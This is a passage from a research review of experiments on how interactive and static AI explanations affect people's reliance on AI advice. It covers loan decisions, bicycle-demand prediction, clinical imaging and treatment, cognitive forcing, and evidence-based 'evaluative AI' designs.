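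He and colleagues suspect that the explanations created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. Consistent with this, participants who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the AI, though the correlation doesn't show which came first. Fatigue may also have contributed. The researchers expected the task to take 30 minutes and paid £4, plus 5 pence for each correct decision. The agent group took 62 minutes on average, and someone who has spent twice as long as expected may accept the advice just to finish.

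The results for the agent need more caution than the rest. He and colleagues added this group as a follow-up after registering their plan for the other four, so they did not randomly assign people across all five groups. Some of the difference between the agent and the dashboard could be due to who took part. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A newer one might describe the tools' results more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive when the AI is wrong. The drop in RSR for the dashboard and the two menu-based chatbots does not depend on the later group.

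No group saw a static explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people over-relied on the AI because the explanations were interactive or because they had explanations at all. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests the latter. Participants who read a neutrally worded explanation written by a language model followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but were no more accurate. Explanations don't always lead to over-reliance, since the written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice.

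### A chatbot against written guidance

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with static help, which the loan experiment did not do. The researchers asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the season and the time of day. Everyone worked with the same readable model, which showed how each input raised or lowered its prediction. One group could also ask a chatbot about the model, while the other had written answers to common questions.

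The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect and gave them 16 practice cases with feedback. Participants then made predictions for new cases without the chatbot or the written answers.

People's predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, so they had corrected some of its mistakes. The average error was 100.7 in the chatbot group and 97.9 in the group with written guidance. The chatbot group did slightly better on questions about how the model worked (50% correct against 47%) and where it went wrong (34% against 31%). None of the differences between the groups was significant.

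Kruschel and colleagues do not expect that a far larger sample would change the result much, but 42 people are too few to be sure of that. Their figures are compatible with the chatbot reducing the average error by about 10 rentals or increasing it by about 15. Participants also made only modest use of either kind of help, so a difference between the two would be harder to detect.

The experiment also doesn't show that the explanations enabled people to beat the model. Feedback on the practice cases may have helped them, as may common knowledge, such as that fewer people cycle in strong winds. The planned full study will vary the plots, the type of assistance and the feedback separately, and will include a group with no assistance.

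### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. In the admissions and income experiments, the right answer was whatever the model predicted, so learning how the model worked could only help. In the loan experiment, following the model's reasoning led to the wrong answer in three cases out of ten. An explanation can teach people how a model works without helping them make better decisions, because knowing why the AI reached a conclusion doesn't tell them whether it is true. This may also be why the review by Bertrand and colleagues looks more favourable than the experiments by Liu and He, which measured decisions.

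Tasks also differ in how easily people can check an explanation against what they already know. Anyone can see whether a heat map highlights the cat in a photo or the carpet behind it, and most people can tell that something is odd when a model predicts more cycling in strong winds. Few people know how much a prior conviction should raise the chance of missing a court date. In Liu and colleagues' pilot, participants saw that the AI treated violent offences as a sign that a defendant would comply with the terms of release. One participant thought it should be the other way around but had no way to check.

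*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form of support depended on the task, and that explanations from a language model worked best for language-based logical reasoning. This makes sense if what matters is being able to check the explanation, since readers can compare each step of an argument with the text.

Mindlin and colleagues chose their task partly for this reason. They had first tried a diabetes dataset with 80 computer science students, some of whom looked up medical terms online or guessed. Students also struggled to remember numerical thresholds from one case to the next. The researchers then switched to an income dataset, whose attributes were mostly familiar categories. The benefit of dialogue they found in the main experiment may therefore be smaller for users who don't know the subject, or for models that depend on precise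 measurements.

The AI's error rate also matters, as does whether people know about it. In the bicycle experiment, the model was often badly wrong, and participants were warned about this and given feedback that exposed its mistakes. They corrected it with either kind of help. The people judging loan applicants had an AI that was usually right, and many seem to have treated its explanations as further reasons to agree.

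Finally, several of the interactive versions contained more information than the versions they were compared with. The expert in the image experiment could explain machine learning from scratch. Editable admissions profiles let people create as many examples as they wanted, while one of the static groups had 20. It is therefore hard to attribute the improvement to interaction alone. Liu and colleagues' interactive version also had extra content, numerical weights for each feature, but it produced no improvement.

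The fairest comparisons gave both groups access to the same information. He and colleagues offered the same five tools through a dashboard and a menu-based chatbot, and users' accuracy and reliance were much the same with both. Kruschel and colleagues compared a chatbot with written answers on the topics it was designed to handle, and the written answers did about as well. Only Mindlin and colleagues found a clear advantage for dialogue when the content was equal, and it was in users' understanding of the model.

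Even there, the cause of the benefit is uncertain. People in the dialogue group chose their own questions, which may have made them think harder. They also read one short answer at a time, while the static group was given the whole report at once, so some of the benefit may have come from having less to read.

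## What have tests with clinicians found?

Clinicians should benefit more than the public from interactive explanations, because they can check a model's reasons against their medical knowledge. In the tests so far, most liked being able to question or steer a system, but researchers rarely recorded whether the clinicians' diagnoses or treatments improved. Most of the evidence on clinicians' decisions comes from studies of static explanations, such as marks on a scan.

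### Pathologists steering an image search

One of the earliest interactive tests was also the closest to real diagnosis. In *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019) studied pathologists using a search engine for images of tissue. The pathologist selects part of a patient's slide, and a neural network finds similar images from past cases for her to compare. The results serve as an explanation by example, but the network might match images by a different feature from the one she cares about, such as the colour of the tissue instead of the shape of the glands.

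Cai and colleagues added tools that let pathologists refine the image search by marking the region that mattered, choosing good examples from the results, or asking for more or less of a medical feature. With these tools, pathologists found images that were more useful for diagnosis than those from an ordinary search interface, and they trusted the algorithm more. Their diagnoses were no less accurate, but the researchers did not report a gain in accuracy.

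The pathologists also used the tools to test the algorithm, changing the search to see how it responded. This helped them work out whether an odd result was the algorithm's mistake or their own. Such checking might make interactive explanations safer. But if people trust an algorithm more and are no more accurate with it, the extra trust is a benefit only if they trusted it too little before.

### Interfaces for exploring a risk model

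Later interactive tests mostly measured what clinicians thought of an interface. Slack and colleagues asked 45 healthcare workers to answer questions about a diabetes model using a chatbot, TalkToModel, and a dashboard. In future, 73% would rather use TalkToModel, and as a group they answered more questions correctly with it. The questions were about the model, such as which input mattered most to a prediction, and participants did not have to decide whether the model was right about a patient.

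In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023), healthcare experts tried a what-if dashboard. Most liked changing a patient's measurements and seeing how the predicted risk responded. One thought it could show patients what would happen "if they have lower blood sugar". That would be risky, because the patient's real risk may not change with the prediction. Participants trusted the parts that showed other patients' data, but at least three distrusted a chart they did not understand.

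In *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025), Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues combined a dashboard and a chatbot on one screen and tested the system with 30 health professionals, including 23 nurses and only two physicians. The diabetes risk model was trained on the same 768 patient records as the one in EXMOS, the study in which health workers retrained a diabetes model. For some measurements, the screen compared the range of values that most influenced the model with the range that medical research links to diabetes. Participants completed four tasks, such as deciding which of two patients was in a more critical condition, and rated the system after each one.

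Of the 30 participants, 29 said the chatbot helped them understand the explanations, and 28 said the scientific evidence increased their trust. They rated both understandability (4.05 against 3.77) and trust (3.88 against 3.37) higher for the chatbot task than for the first task. However, 26 found the system's recommendations too generic because these left out matters such as a patient's finances or other illnesses.

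The rise in the ratings is weak evidence for the chatbot. Everyone did the chatbot task last, and its questions came from a different questionnaire. The team also excluded people who asked few questions or irrelevant ones, and some of these people may have disliked the chatbot. No group used the dashboard alone, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot added to it.

Samimi and colleagues also write that the evidence "calibrated" trust. Calibrated trust would be higher when the model is right about a patient than when it is wrong, but they did not measure this. The model was right on 73.3% of the test records, while predicting "no diabetes" for everyone would have been right on about 65%. Seventeen participants felt more confident because the model's ranges overlapped with the medical ones, but a model can use sensible ranges and still be wrong about one patient in four. The screen mostly showed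 evidence that supported the model's reasoning, and Samimi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians also need the opposing evidence.

### What five people can show

Barbu and colleagues made the fairest comparison of a chatbot and a dashboard in a medical setting, because both offered the same heart disease model and explanation methods. Each participant used both interfaces, in varying order. But the results came from only five people. They had recruited ten and excluded five, whose questionnaires showed signs that they had used AI to write their answers or had taken part only for the payment. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and master's students in public health and physiotherapy.

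The chatbot scored a median of two points higher out of five than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and self-reported understanding. Median ratings of trust and likely future use were the same for both. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces equally on everything. Four of the five participants correctly named the input that mattered most for a particular patient when they used the chatbot, while none did with the dashboard.

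All three follow-up interviewees wanted a single tool that combined the chatbot with the dashboard. One thought a dashboard looked more professional in a clinic and showed that its user had expertise. That has little to do with understanding the model, but it could affect whether clinicians use a chatbot in front of patients or colleagues.

These samples are too small to show how common any result is. If four out of five people succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be from 28% to 99%. If three out of three want a combined tool, the true share among similar users could still be below a third. The questions also differed slightly, since participants had to describe the model when using the chatbot but the dataset when using the dashboard.

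A test with five people can still reveal a design fault. When asked to describe the model that predicted heart disease, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat. The prediction came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the prediction by how well the chatbot writes, so the interface should label the two models clearly.

Barbu and colleagues did not ask participants to diagnose anyone, so this test doesn't show whether either interface would improve decisions.

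### What an explanation adds to a prediction

The interactive tests provide little evidence about decisions, so tests of static explanations are the best available guide. Chatbots and dashboards typically offer the same feature attributions, heat maps and examples that researchers have tested in fixed form, so static tests show how clinicians react to the content. They can't show what clinicians would do if they could edit a record or ask another question. Doing so might help clinicians catch a wrong prediction, but it might also make the advice more convincing, which may have happened in He and colleagues' experiment with loan decisions.

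Static tests are most informative when they separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The participants estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, 65 in each of three stages. They worked first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images the model had seen in training. A doctor might reason similarly, by recalling a 30-week fetus that looked like this one.

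| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates that agreed with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Seeing the prediction reduced participants' average error by almost eight days. Adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance. The explanation also made participants slightly more confident, and this increase was statistically significant. Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance did not change significantly. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its prediction every time.

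The experiment had ten participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Nicolson and colleagues also used a statistical test that treats the stages as if different people took part in each, which makes a real effect harder to detect. The explanations always came last, so practice or tiredness may have influenced the results. Sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements, so estimating it by eye was unfamiliar, which may have made them more willing to accept advice.

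Individual results varied far more than the averages show. When the explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two participants agreed with the model on every image in both stages. Some participants' estimates got worse with explanations. Age, clinical experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

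People who said the explanations helped them tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error). If clinicians can tell whether explanations help them, an interactive system could let them switch the explanations off. However, the correlation comes from ten people, and Nicolson and colleagues tested many possible factors. They also cite an earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much it influenced their prescribing.

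### Judging reliance on an estimate

RAIR and RSR, the ratios for switching to correct advice and keeping correct answers, need answers that are either right or wrong. An estimate of a fetus's age is only more or less accurate, so Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far a person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

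A score of 0 means that the person ignored the model's estimate, 0.5 that they moved halfway towards it, and 1 that they adopted it. The average was 0.65 with predictions alone and 0.71 with explanations, a difference that was not significant.

They define relying on the model as appropriate if its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's initial estimate, and as over-reliance if it was further away. Under-reliance is failing to rely on the model when its estimate was closer. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

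This definition can count a good decision as a bad one. Suppose a fetus is 200 days old. A sonographer first estimates 220 days, and the model estimates 175. Her estimate is 20 days off and the model's is 25 days off, so the model's is worse. She then moves halfway towards the model's estimate, to 197.5 days. If that counts as relying on the model, it counts as over-reliance, although her error has fallen from 20 days to 2.5.

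Nicolson and colleagues intended the measure to show whether people were justified in relying on the model, not whether their estimates improved. This avoids giving people credit for luck, but it ignores the benefit of averaging two estimates that err in opposite directions. The score also needs to be compared with that of someone who always copied the model. That person's score would be the share of images on which the model's estimate was better than their own, which could be high for a model this accurate. Without this comparison, a score of 69% doesn't show that people could tell when to trust the model.

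### Clinicians who ignore good advice

A larger trial on brain scans gives more reason to think that explanations can help. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) first described what appears to be the same trial that *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less expert clinicians, including medical trainees. They checked the same 50 head scans for bleeding in the brain in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with both the prediction and marks on the scan. The sessions came in random order, which avoids the problem of explanations always coming last.

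*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct AI advice with marks on the scan multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no AI. A clinician who would otherwise diagnose 75 of 100 scans correctly would then diagnose about 85 correctly. Some of this gain came from the prediction itself rather than the marks, and the result covers only cases where the AI was right. But Gaube and colleagues found that the marked scans reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved performance, especially on difficult cases with bleeding.

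Clinicians were slightly more confident with correct advice marked on the scan than without AI, and rated marked advice as slightly more useful than the prediction alone. Reading time did not fall significantly, which would make sense if they used the marks to check the scan. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, so she can see whether there is blood. A SHAP score for heart rate gives a cardiologist much less to check.

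Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice caused more errors overall than accepting wrong advice. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, so clinicians had four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Suppose a clinician reviews 50 scans, rejecting 15% of the correct advice and accepting half of the wrong advice. She makes six errors by rejecting good advice and five by accepting bad advice, even though she is much more likely to err when the advice is wrong.

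Experiments in other specialties have also found clinicians ignoring good advice. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy, made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and they under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it. Explanations might solve this problem, but these experiments did not test them.

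Radiologists reading mammograms followed the AI much more closely. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, they were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and wrong 72% of the time when it was incorrect. They seldom opened the numerical explanations but often looked at the heat map, frequently before seeing the suggestion. Errors still did not differ significantly between the experimental groups. The study was a pilot, and the effect of a heat map may depend on whether doctors can see what it highlights.

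### Explanations that persuade

Some researchers count it as a success when clinicians accept more advice. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. The participants made a decision about each written case, saw the system's advice and decided again. They were more likely to accept the advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when they saw the result alone or with a SHAP chart. Usability scores also rose, from 60 out of 100 with the result alone to 69 with SHAP and 73 with both SHAP and a clinical explanation.

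Clinicians clearly found the plain explanation more usable, and those who accepted more advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction. But greater acceptance improves care only if the advice is right, and a fluent clinical explanation might be just as persuasive when the recommendation is wrong.

Doctors' opinions can also be poor evidence about the model whose reasoning they are supposed to be judging. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight doctors to assess explanations for ten real patients who had lost consciousness. The model had to distinguish epileptic seizures from fainting and from seizures with a psychological cause. One type of explanation named two features that supported the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to a different one, and a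 third ruled out the alternatives. The third type was a sensible one to test because doctors often reason by ruling things out.

The researchers used the two features that LIME ranked highest as the supporting features. If medical experts had not listed one of these as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked feature from the experts' list. This makes the explanation more plausible but less faithful to the model. If the model had relied on something medically absurd, as the pneumonia model did with asthma, the doctors would not have seen it. The survey can show which forms of argument doctors like, but not whether explanations help them find a model's faults. It also did not compare doctors' diagnoses with and without explanations.

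Language models can now write the kind of clinical explanation that surgeons preferred, but early results are mixed. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on an experiment that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction, and seeing explanations before making their own assessment made people rely more on the AI. DHInsights, describing what may be the same experiment, reports that explanations from a language model did not significantly change physicians' accuracy, but their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. This helps because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague.

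The form of a written explanation seems to matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested several forms with radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI. A list of possible diagnoses, although a familiar format to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This may be because such a list contains no argument to check.

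### Accepting part of a recommendation

Treatment decisions often have several parts, but most of these experiments treat advice as something a clinician accepts or rejects. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians make decisions about real patient cases with help from an AI system that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI.

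Some clinicians ignored the recommendations and some trusted them, but many followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". For example, a doctor might start the suggested drug to raise blood pressure but wait an hour before giving more fluid. RAIR and RSR don't cover such a decision, because it neither fully adopts the recommendation nor fully rejects it.

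Of the tests of static explanations, this one best supports the case for interaction. A doctor who wants to delay the fluid would want to know whether the rest of the recommendation still makes sense, which a static explanation can't show. But the experiment doesn't show that negotiated decisions were better. There was no clear right answer to compare them with, because doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis and patients can do badly even after the best possible decision.

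### Why more trust is a warning

Reviews find that explanations have no consistent effect on clinicians' trust in AI. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, screened 778 publications and found ten studies that measured this effect. Trust rose in five of them and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, it could rise or fall depending on the explanation. Clear, short and relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it.

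The five positive results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The largest of the five studies surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI's results explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. The survey linked two opinions but did not measure the effect of giving physicians an explanation. Another of the five did not report how many clinicians took part. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies.

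One of the ten also tested accuracy, with 117 emergency and internal medicine doctors and 106 radiologists. Marks on X-rays helped the emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnose more accurately, though the result was only just significant. The marks did not significantly help the radiologists. Neither group became more confident, so measuring only confidence would have missed the benefit.

Naiseh and colleagues studied 41 medical practitioners who used software to help them prescribe chemotherapy. Of the four types of explanation they compared, counterfactuals and similar past cases were the easiest to understand. Practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, physicians and pharmacists sometimes misunderstood explanations, used them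 only to confirm what they already thought, or skipped them because they found them long or redundant. An interactive system could shorten explanations, but it could also make it easier for clinicians to look for confirmation.

Clinicians' trust in an AI system predicts to some extent how much they rely on it. Barbu and colleagues cite an experiment by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists classified skin lesions. The dermatologists' reported trust explained up to 24% of the variation in their reliance on the AI. Both over-reliance and under-reliance occurred at the extremes of trust. The experiment tested how trust relates to reliance, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have changed either.

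If explanations can raise clinicians' trust without helping them spot wrong advice, a developer can use them to win trust in a poor system. Suppose a hospital can choose between a tool that is correct for 95 of every 100 patients but gives no reasons and one that is correct for 80 and gives attractive explanations. If its clinicians choose by trust, they may pick the less accurate tool and get 15 more wrong predictions per 100 patients. The explanations would have to help them catch those 15 extra errors to make up the difference.

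The practitioners in Naiseh and colleagues' study could not use explanations to spot wrong advice. This weakens a reasonable argument for choosing a tool that explains its advice. A stated accuracy comes from somebody else's test and may not hold for a particular hospital's patients, whereas an explanation seems to let a doctor check the case in front of her. But she can do so only if she can tell good explanations from bad ones. Interactive explanations probably carry at least as much risk as static ones, since doctors could trust a convenient chatbot for reasons unrelated to the accuracy of the model behind it.

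### The missing trial in live care

No published trial appears to have given clinicians an interactive explanation while they treated real patients and measured the patients' outcomes. The tests in this section used written scenarios, stored images or past records, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Even the brain scan trial took place outside the emergency department, without its interruptions and legal risks. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) examined explanations for a tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, but it assessed how well 30 doctors and nurses understood SHAP values and what they thought of them, not patient outcomes.

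A trial in live care would need to compare the same model with no explanation, a static explanation and an interactive explanation. If 10% of patients have a bad outcome when clinicians see only the prediction, and an explanation reduces this to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if they assigned whole wards to each version, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

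Smaller trials could measure things that affect patient outcomes, such as missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and how often doctors overrule correct advice. These trials would give hospitals better evidence than another questionnaire, and could also show whether clinicians still open the explanations after the first few weeks. Two participants in Samimi and colleagues' study suspected that they would need the chatbot less once they knew the charts, but their sessions lasted less than an hour, which was too short to test this.

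## Which designs help people reject wrong advice?

In the loan and chemotherapy experiments, explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at noticing its mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI fact-checking, divides the proposed remedies into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The appropriate remedy depends on why people accept wrong advice.

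### Why explanations can make mistakes more convincing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rarely examine each explanation. Simply having explanations can improve that impression. A loan officer who sees a chart beside every prediction may conclude that the system works well, even if she hasn't read the chart for the current applicant.

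Engaging with an explanation may not protect people from wrong advice. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) cites experiments in which people who engaged with explanations seemed to think they understood them and became overconfident in their decisions.

Expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but only somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without reasoning, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the public 76%. When the AI added written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

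### Checking has to be worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake, so people check only when being right is worth the work. Many explanations barely reduce the work of checking. For example, if an AI explains its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient, checking the list takes about as long as estimating the calories from scratch.

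They tested this account on 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. A route in words ("left, up, right") did no better than the answer alone. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

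The effect of the bonus suggests that online experiments may exaggerate how often professionals would accept bad advice, since professionals have more at stake. But a doctor on a busy ward also has less time to spare for checking. A bigger problem is that few real explanations contain a sign of error as obvious as a wall. A SHAP chart for a wrong prediction looks much like one for a correct prediction.

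### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI states where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that names Ulm. The person can check the answer against that sentence. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the highlight is not enough to verify the answer, because the rest of the review may be negative.

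Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In 21, people and AI together did not beat whichever of the two did better alone. In three, they did, but they did so even without the explanation, when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other five tests succeeded, and they were the only ones in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Two of those five used interactive explanations. The perfect split may partly reflect the fact that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. Still, it fits the maze experiments and explains why learning how a model works so often fails to improve decisions.

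Checking an explanation can also let people confirm an AI's answer but not rule it out. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. Similarly, a radiologist who finds no blood where the AI has marked a brain scan knows that the mark is wrong, but still has to search the rest of the scan.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. That is true of the scan, because the blood is there whether or not the neural network relied on that spot. But faithfulness matters for the heart patient, because nothing on the doctor's screen can show whether his arteries are narrow. She can only judge whether the model's reasons are sound, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead her about them. What-if analysis can't show whether his arteries are narrow either. It can expose a suspicious reason,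 such as a heart rate lowered by a beta-blocker, but discarding that reason doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, and the prediction might still be correct.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca and colleagues tested it online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

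One forcing design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. A second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third hid it until they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain. The table shows how well people found the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

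| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people accept a quarter fewer wrong answers, but people without any AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people in the forcing groups made slightly less use of good suggestions. Judging by the averages, they found the ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the explanation immediately. The forcing designs did not differ significantly, so a button may work about as well as a 30-second wait.

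Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, which could widen the gap between users. This holds for the full task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of right answers rose with forcing from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

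The average ratings only weakly support the claim the paper is known for, that people liked the most effective designs least. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not find the task harder, and their slightly lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted or liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, perhaps because those who accept its answers are more content with it.

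Having people answer before they see the AI's advice is not enough by itself. Everyone did this in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, but people who used the GPT-4 agent still gave up most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies cognitive forcing to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

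### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller's evaluative AI removes the recommendation. He illustrates the idea with two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. With evaluative AI, the heart patient's doctor might ask about narrowed arteries, see the evidence for and against that diagnosis, and then ask about another. Miller intends this for important decisions that are rare enough to leave the person time to explore.

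Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates a "weight of evidence" for each piece of information:

$$W=\log\frac{\text{share of cases with }h\text{ that show }e}{\text{share of cases without }h\text{ that show }e}$$

Here *W* is the weight, *h* is the possibility being considered, and *e* is one piece of information about the case. Suppose 40% of people with heart disease have an ST depression as large as this patient's, compared with 10% of people without it. The measurement then multiplies the odds of disease by four, and its weight is log 4, or about 1.4. Information that is more common without the disease has a negative weight. The program adds the weights, so it can count the same evidence twice if two measurements tend to go together.

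Le and colleagues asked 302 lay people to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against each price. The model was wrong about six of the houses.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every price |
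|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Showing people evidence for every price reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by 21 percentage points without taking them longer. Their probability estimates were also slightly better. The 53% is not all over-reliance in the usual sense, because people in that group never saw the prediction and would sometimes have made the same mistake without help. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show how often. Withholding the prediction doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. In a follow-up that asked people to explain their choices, the evidence for one house strongly favored a medium price, and everyone in that group chose it, although the true price was high.

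Later tests were less encouraging. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. He scored them by the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People who saw only the AI's recommendation scored 0.173, people without AI 0.200, and people with evaluative AI 0.230. The differences could be due to chance, especially with only four estimates per person, but they give no sign that evaluative AI helped. People also took about ten seconds longer per case with evaluative AI than with a recommendation.

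In this version, people had to click to see the evidence, and only 63% opened both sides every time. Participants in all the AI groups also mentioned fewer of the individuals' characteristics when explaining their decisions, which suggests that they did less of the thinking themselves. The results probably also differed because Le and colleagues used a model that was wrong half the time, so hiding its predictions protected people from many mistakes. Kornowicz's model was right about 75% of the time, so hiding its recommendation also deprived people of useful advice.

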